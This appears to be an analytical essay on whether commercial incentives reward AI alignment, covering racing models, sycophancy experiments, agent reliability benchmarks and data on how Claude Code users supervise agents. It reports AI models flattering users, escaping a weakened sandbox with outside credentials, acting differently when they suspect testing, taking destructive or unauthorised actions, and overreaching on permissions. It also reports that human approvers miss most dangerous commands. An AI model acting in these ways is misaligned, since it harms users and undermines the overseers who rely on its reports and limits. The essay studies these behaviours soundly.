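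Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee, which the developer raises to cover the cost. New liability for the developer usually increases safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly lowers profits and may reduce investment. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout, including audits that measure safety correctly. Policies would be less effective if auditors missed the same faults that buyers miss.

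### Racing to release first

The developer in Tsoy's model has no deadline, but real developers have rivals, and safety work takes time. If fixing the billing agent delays its release by three months, and the developer loses $40 million a year in customers who sign up with a rival and stay there, the fix is no longer worthwhile, because honesty would cost the developer $60 million and earn it at most $50 million.

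Askell and colleagues described how companies can end up in a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they all end up in roughly the same competitive position but with more dangerous products. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dario Amodei compared the industry to one. A price war has the same structure, but customers mostly gain from it.

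Drug companies also profit from being first, and Askell and colleagues asked why they do not race in this way. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also acknowledged that being first in AI may not be much of an advantage. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think this often outweighs the benefits of being first.

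The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. In the model, the transition takes 18 months when the companies race, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three companies jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

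Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then makes the commercial prize attractive enough that companies race at that speed. So the model shows only what would have to be true for companies to accept such a risk, not whether they would. Gan divides the extra danger between two causes, competition for the prize and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition accounts for 65 per cent of the extra danger on average, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

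In this model, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 per cent even if every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. One company slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. The model excludes revenue from customers during the race from the companies' payoffs, so it cannot be used to test whether customers would slow them down.

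In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about self-interest. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing cannot last and they hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

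This resembles claim 2, except that the companies are responding to fear for their own profits rather than to customers' demands. A developer that expected a misaligned system to destroy its business would have reason to slow down even if no customer asked. But the companies count only their own losses, so a danger that is large for the public and modest for them does not stop the race. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that can develop a stronger system internally before showing it to anyone can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

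Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back when the risk is high, while those in Gan's model keep racing at a risk of 75 per cent. One reason is that Gan chose the strength of the prize to produce that result. Another is that Gan's companies each choose one level of research effort for the whole race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other during it. How well companies can observe their rivals may therefore matter as much as how dangerous they think AI is.

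*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Participants in the laboratory experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they took their opponent's earlier actions into account. A game is very different from a company's decision to release a model, but the result suggests that a developer's caution may depend on its position in the market.

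Competition can also reward safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes "races to the top", in which companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products to the extent that consumers want them and can tell which products are safer. It leaves open whether such races would outweigh races to the bottom.

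If that condition matters, companies should favour safety research that customers notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about improving human feedback, which can also make a chatbot more useful. Only one involved deliberately building misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little further incentive to build such models.

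These counts are more than two years old and omit unpublished work. Research on how models work internally is a large exception, making up 24 per cent of the papers even though it benefits customers much less directly. The founders' concern about AI risks, an important motive at all three companies, may explain some of that work.

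## Experiments on what users prefer and forgive

The best-known experimental evidence that alignment makes a product more valuable comes from research on human feedback, which also accounts for much of the companies' published safety research. In 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the largest language models, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It had learned to continue text from the internet, so a person who asked it for a story might get a list of similar requests.

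For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train versions of GPT-3 that did what users asked. The contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' own answers. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

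Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

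This is good evidence for claim 1 if alignment means doing what the user asks. It is weaker evidence about alignment in the narrower sense, because GPT-3 was mostly failing to attempt the task, not deceiving anyone or exceeding its permissions. The judges were also contractors following OpenAI's guidelines, not customers spending their own money. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests too, and when users asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

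### The alignment tax

The training made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the feedback stage. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one of the affected tests but still did worse on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

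A recent experiment found almost no such tax. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. It scored 53.0 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 54.3 per cent for the standard version. On another test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for the standard version. Naveed and Fain changed only the model's instructions, so they did not measure what it would cost to train a model this way. People did, however, give the accuracy-first version lower ratings.

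### Users who prefer flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It is a form of misalignment when the developer and the user wanted honest advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026; first released in 2025) and found sycophancy in all of them. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

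Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how users respond to flattery. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

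| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the AI that made them less likely to apologise. In the remaining experiment, some of the 801 participants were told that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the same words more when they thought a human had written them, but flattery swayed their judgment just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

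The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference may come from people disliking an AI that tells them off. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

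Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so bad advice could do real harm. People with a flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful throughout than people with a neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood, although economists might expect users to discount flattery after repeated use. They ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not rate the chatbot lower as a result.

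In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they found that a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore reflect the benefits of being criticised.

Naveed and Fain found a limit to how much flattery users reward. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the standard version. But versions told to flatter users did no better than the standard one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one test. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the AI's feedback, and the accuracy-first version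 made no detectable difference to the quality of the final email. Users have little reason to accept a less pleasant assistant if its honesty doesn't visibly improve their work.

Both teams paid their participants, so the results show which AI people like when it is free, but not how much a customer would pay for a more honest one.

### When flattery backfires

Supporters of the business case can cite experiments in which users relied less on sycophantic chatbots. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants had to use a chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with only 29 of the 50 given a chatbot that always agreed with them.

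Half of each group learned the correct answers as they went along. In the group with the agreeable chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly only among people who had learned them. Among the others, 16 followed the chatbot throughout, but 15 of these still said its answers were unreliable, most of them because it kept agreeing with their guesses. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's sycophancy was highly exaggerated. She also rejected 70 of the 170 people who took part, some because the chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing.

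Users may forgive subtler flattery. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. Users found the chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it praised them and also shifted towards their opinions, but they trusted it more when it shifted towards their opinions in a neutral tone. A developer that learned from these users would remove the compliments and keep the agreement, which is what doubters of the business case predict.

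People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference for this kind of experiment. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one to solve technical problems, and nobody told them to expect a difference. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. Ordinary customers are more like these novices, unless a reviewer or a rival company tells them what to look for.

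However, an honest assistant need not be unpopular. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave balanced views, 5.17 for one that agreed with the user and 4.56 for one that opposed the user. Only the opposing chatbot scored significantly below the others. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether users disliked their accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them or because of how it disagreed. If the problem is mostly how it disagreed, developers could fix it without giving up accuracy.

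### How ratings teach a model to flatter

A developer can end up selling flattery without meaning to. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers represents the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but raters choose the more flattering one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to score it higher by

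ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

The next stage trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the answers differ only in flattery, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), or about 7.4 when β = 0.1. A model that flattered users in half its answers would then do so in 88 per cent of them, even though raters only slightly preferred flattery.

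These figures are invented, but they show how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The same process would train flattery away if raters noticed how it harmed them and chose it less than half the time. The experiments suggest they often don't notice. The risk is real, since OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 Nature paper, written by three members of their own team, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

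Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That is persuasive for personal advice, where users may never find out that the advice was bad, but less so for the company with the billing software, which loses money if its agent praises a faulty repair. The buyer is not always the user, however, and Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, whether or not that is good for them. Such a business would pay extra for the 13 per cent increase in willingness to return that Cheng and colleagues measured.

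### Errors people do not forgive

Older experiments on honest errors found nearly the opposite problem, in which people give up on a machine that would have served them well. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants forecast how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could earn a bonus based on either a person's forecasts (usually their own) or those of a statistical model, which was more accurate in every experiment.

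People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was generally true even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors cut confidence in it from 3.04 to about 2.5 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly when they saw their own errors, which were larger on average than the model's.

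These participants demanded more than a failure rate that beat the alternative, which is all that a buyer who cared only about results would require. This helps the business case, because visible errors can lose a developer more customers than the errors justify. Users of language models may react similarly. Carro describes a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which an AI's confidently wrong answers severely damaged trust, which recovered very slowly.

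People are more willing to use a model they know is imperfect if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people forecast students' test scores after learning that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and on average they moved its forecasts by less than 5 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model. Having some control also made people more tolerant of the model's errors.

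The participants did better because having control led them to use the more accurate forecaster. The finding complicates claim 3, though, because a developer whose customers complain about errors can either reduce the errors or add a button that lets customers approve or amend each result. The button is probably cheaper, and it may satisfy customers even if they rarely catch errors with it.

### When stakes and capability change

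The sycophancy experiments used the same model throughout and did not vary how serious a failure would be, so they cannot show whether users become less tolerant as systems grow more capable (claim 2). The best experimental evidence on stakes comes from surveys about self-driving cars, but these concern accidents, which are failures of reliability rather than alignment.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Some judged the risks of human-driven cars and others those of self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted and calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents wanted the risk from self-driving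 cars to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent added 549 people in South Korea and also looked at less serious accidents. The table shows how safe a self-driving car had to be, as a multiple of a human-driven car's safety.

| Worst result of the accident | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 3.5 | 3.5 |
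| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These ratios are higher for deaths than for property damage, so people hold machines to an especially strict standard when lives are at stake. If people only wanted fewer serious accidents of every kind, they would be stricter with both types of car and the ratios would stay the same. The difference supports claim 2, but only modestly. From property damage to deaths, the extra strictness grows by about a third in China, where it dips for injuries, and by just over half in South Korea.

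People's stated limits on risk are also a poor guide to their behaviour. Half the South Koreans surveyed said they would accept no more than about 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars. The real figure was 85, and people there still travelled by car because it was useful. Customers who tell a survey that an AI system is too risky may likewise keep using it.

There is less evidence on how capability affects what users prefer and forgive. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT at three sizes, and contractors preferred it to GPT-3 at every size, so the value of following instructions did not disappear as models grew. But the researchers did not test whether people forgave the larger models less.

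*Algorithm Aversion* offers a hint, because its statistical model outperformed people by much more in some experiments than in others. People made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model when forecasting students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent more when ranking states. The significance tests can be converted into a correlation between seeing the model err and rejecting it, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.38 and 0.23 in two experiments on students' success, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two on states. People seem to have been more forgiving where the model was further ahead, the reverse of claim 2. The comparison is weak because the two tasks also differed in difficulty and, for the most part, in where the researchers found participants.

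Another experiment suggests why tolerance might rise. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others under stricter rules. Those with the easy target chose the model less often because they were more confident they could manage without it. If a system becomes able to do work its users can't, they may tolerate more of its failures because they have no better alternative.

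## Measurements of agents' reliability and of the freedom users give them

Businesses that run agents on their own code and accounts can lose a great deal when an agent fails, whereas people in laboratory experiments lose little, so businesses' behaviour is a better test of claim 2. Whether businesses should tighten or loosen control depends partly on whether agents have become more dependable as well as more capable.

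### Whether newer models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

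The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data, then calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Little better |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions | Modest gains on rewording; most models already coped with the rest |
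| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks that succeed, and a score combining both | Much better on the first, mixed on the second |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations |

The consistency score is the chance that two runs of a task end the same way minus the chance that they end differently. For an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, two runs agree 68 per cent of the time and disagree 32 per cent, so the score is only 0.36.

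Testing an erratic agent with only five runs makes it look better than it is. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

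The mixed result on predictability matters most to a manager who wants to avoid giving an agent tasks it will fail. If an agent is 70 per cent confident about every task and right 70 per cent of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help the manager choose which tasks to give it. Newer models got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent did worse. Anthropic found a similar weakness in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, when teams used it for open-ended biology research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's conclusion that it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning it overestimated how original its ideas were.

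Buyers can see fewer failures even when measured reliability improves little. For example, if an agent succeeds on each task 20 per cent of the time and its successor succeeds 50 per cent of the time, consistency falls from 0.36 to 0, even though the successor fails less often on every task.

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but argue that models will stay far from that point because people keep devising harder tasks. This argument applies only to buyers who keep giving agents harder work.

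They also recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. This is claim 2 in the form of advice, which customers may or may not follow.

Rabanser and colleagues' safety measures come closest to measuring value alignment, which the study did not test. An AI judge checked the τ-bench conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong charges, skipped identity checks and cases where customers persuaded the agent to break the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and these look more like mistakes than misalignment.

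### Misbehaviour by model generation

Anthropic tested misalignment more directly before it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, running more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and an agent could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

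| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by about 92 per cent, from roughly 700 scenarios to fewer than 60, in the five months after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which is too small to be meaningful.

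Capability rose as misbehaviour fell. Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's capability index that Mythos 5.2 is nearly twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to complete a given task. This counts against the fear that models must become less obedient as they become more capable. In June, Anthropic likewise reported that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

The sandbox figures do not indicate how often these models misbehave in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a task without escaping a sandbox. The real rate could also be higher than the measured rate, because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier models did.

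An agent that misbehaves less often can still cause greater losses. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, reports that the model took destructive actions in 0.8 per cent of tests, compared with 25 per cent for a model two generations older. It adds that the newer model's greater capability makes such actions more harmful when they occur. The rate fell by a factor of about 31, so the expected loss per task also fell unless the average loss from a destructive action grew by more than that factor. It could have grown that much if buyers moved the agent from a folder of drafts to a live customer database.

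Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when it released Mythos 5.1, even though that model escaped the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5. The company cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

A model's instructions also affect how often it exceeds its permissions. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products, found that Claude Code never went beyond what the user had asked when its instructions included a sentence about getting the user's consent. Without that sentence, it went beyond the request in 17.1 per cent of comparable runs, according to Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report. OpenHands, a product that asks permission before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent,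 compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for Claude Code and two similar products. Changing the model within one product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

A deployer can therefore prevent some misbehaviour by adding a sentence to the model's instructions. This is far cheaper than retraining, but it doesn't change the model itself.

Playtech also describes a study that gave three coding agents 2,208 vague requests for work on servers and other infrastructure. The agents crossed at least one limit in 56 to 68 per cent of runs. Sometimes they carried out the right operation on the wrong server, which is usually an unintentional error. Sometimes they made extra changes nobody had authorised, which is closer to misalignment. Customers may be equally angry about both, but clearer requests should do more to prevent agents from choosing the wrong server than from making unauthorised changes.

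### How much control users keep

If customers tolerate less misalignment as AI grows more capable, they should keep tighter control as they hand over work with more at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

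Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In Anthropic's view, newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of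 turns.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Some newcomers may want automatic approval but not have changed the default yet.

Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder work. Among agents that customers had built, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This may not count against claim 2, because more complex tasks don't necessarily have higher stakes. Tests may catch a fault in a compiler before it does any harm, while a one-line mistake in a payment system can be expensive. Approving every step also becomes impractical when a task has thousands of them.

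People are also leaving agents to work alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work, did find a jump after a release. Its equivalent figure rose above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 appeared, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range. Users may have tried longer jobs on the new model and then returned to shorter ones.

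The turn times Jellyfish measured include time agents spend waiting, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing process to finish. Jellyfish found low supervision in 83 per cent of the longest turns and 9 per cent of the short ones. Much of that difference follows from how turns are defined, because a turn ends when a person types something and can only be long if nobody does so for a long time.

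### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from the agent making fewer requests that deserved refusal. A quarter of sessions started with permission checks switched off, a setting that Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

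To test whether people who approve most permission requests still catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

These testers were working on other people's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. But even if real engineers are much more careful, the result is worrying for a company that relies on human approval for protection. In the earlier contract example, a $200 review that caught only 13.6 per cent of bad drafts would lower the tolerated failure rate from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, because the review would cost more than it saved.

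Anthropic proposed replacing most approvals with "auto mode", in which a separate AI check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same study. If it cost nothing, a check that effective would raise the tolerated rate for the contracts to about 8 per cent. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August.

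Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. An AI grader reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are unusual, and because users chose which mode to work in, the two groups may have been doing different work.

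Auto mode has stopped behaviour that fits the narrow sense of misalignment. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent that only needed to let someone read billing data tried to use a role with full control of the account.

Supporters of the business case can reasonably cite auto mode as evidence. Customers wanted fewer interruptions, and Anthropic could offer that safely only by building a better check. Teams that adopted it also completed about 25 per cent more code changes, although they may already have been more productive. Anthropic sells the product and ran most of the tests, so it had reason to want this result. But the check also reduces the harm that an agent's bad actions do to the customer, which may weaken the commercial pressure to train an agent that doesn't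 attempt them.

### Trust, habit and low stakes

Users may be giving agents more freedom because the agents have become more reliable. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Sensible users would intervene less as the failure rate fell, so the decline doesn't show how much failure they tolerate.

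Habit explains better than earned trust why the testers missed dangerous commands more often as a session went on, since the later commands were no less dangerous than the earlier ones. The two are hard to separate completely, because after 50 harmless requests a person has some reason to think the next one is harmless too and not worth reading. If an agent rarely misbehaves, its reviewers will therefore be least attentive when it does.

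People also defer to agents on matters of judgement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one of the available options. The analysts chose the option it favoured 86 per cent of the time. Because the assignment was random, their own opinions cannot explain such a high figure. Such questions often have several reasonable answers, so the analysts did not necessarily do worse work, but they had less control over it than a manager might suppose.

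Low stakes probably explain much of the freedom users allow. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can test work before using it. Under the formula for tolerated failure rates, a buyer who can easily undo mistakes should accept many of them. The engineer Addy Osmani similarly suggests, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), asking how much autonomy each task deserves and what checking would justify that much.

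But many users don't adjust their settings task by task. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 48 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let it, explicitly or in practice, run any command, however risky.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which is the best evidence that they are still paying attention. Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, before the agent has done any damage. This supports the view that people have moved their oversight to where it is most useful, at least for mistakes that are visible in a plan. An agent that intended to rewrite a failing test might not mention it in the plan. Users may also reject plans because of personal preference, so the 39 per cent does not measure how many bad plans they catch.

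Habit therefore seems to best explain why users approve nearly every individual step. Trust and low stakes better explain why they leave agents alone for longer. Almost all of this evidence comes from one AI developer, and most of it concerns programmers, who are better able than most users to check an agent's work.

### Growing use and shrinking tolerance

According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that show signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Doubters could argue that customers are not becoming less tolerant, because they are quickly adopting agents that still misbehave.

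Customers can use an agent more while tolerating fewer failures, because use depends on the gap between how often the agent fails and how often its buyer can accept failure. Suppose a company can accept failures in 10 per cent of its routine edits but only 1 per cent of its changes to a live system. It uses an agent with an 8 per cent failure rate for the edits alone. A better agent fails on 0.5 per cent of both, so the company gives it the same number of edits and an equal number of changes to the live system. Use has doubled, and the average failure rate the company can tolerate across the agent's work has fallen from 10 to 5.5 per cent.

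Use can also grow while average tolerance rises, if most new customers want agents for low-stakes jobs such as meeting reminders. Neither case requires any customer to change their standards for a given job. Total use, approval rates and hours of unsupervised work therefore cannot show whether claim 2 is true unless someone also records what was at stake in each job.

Useful data would group tasks by how serious a failure would be and track each group across several generations of models. For each group, researchers would need to know how often the agent failed, how much people checked its work, and the failure rate at which they stopped giving it that work. The data would support Claim 2 if customers gave up on agents at lower failure rates in the groups where failure is more serious, and if they gave more of those tasks to more capable models. The data should also separate honest errors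 from unauthorised actions.

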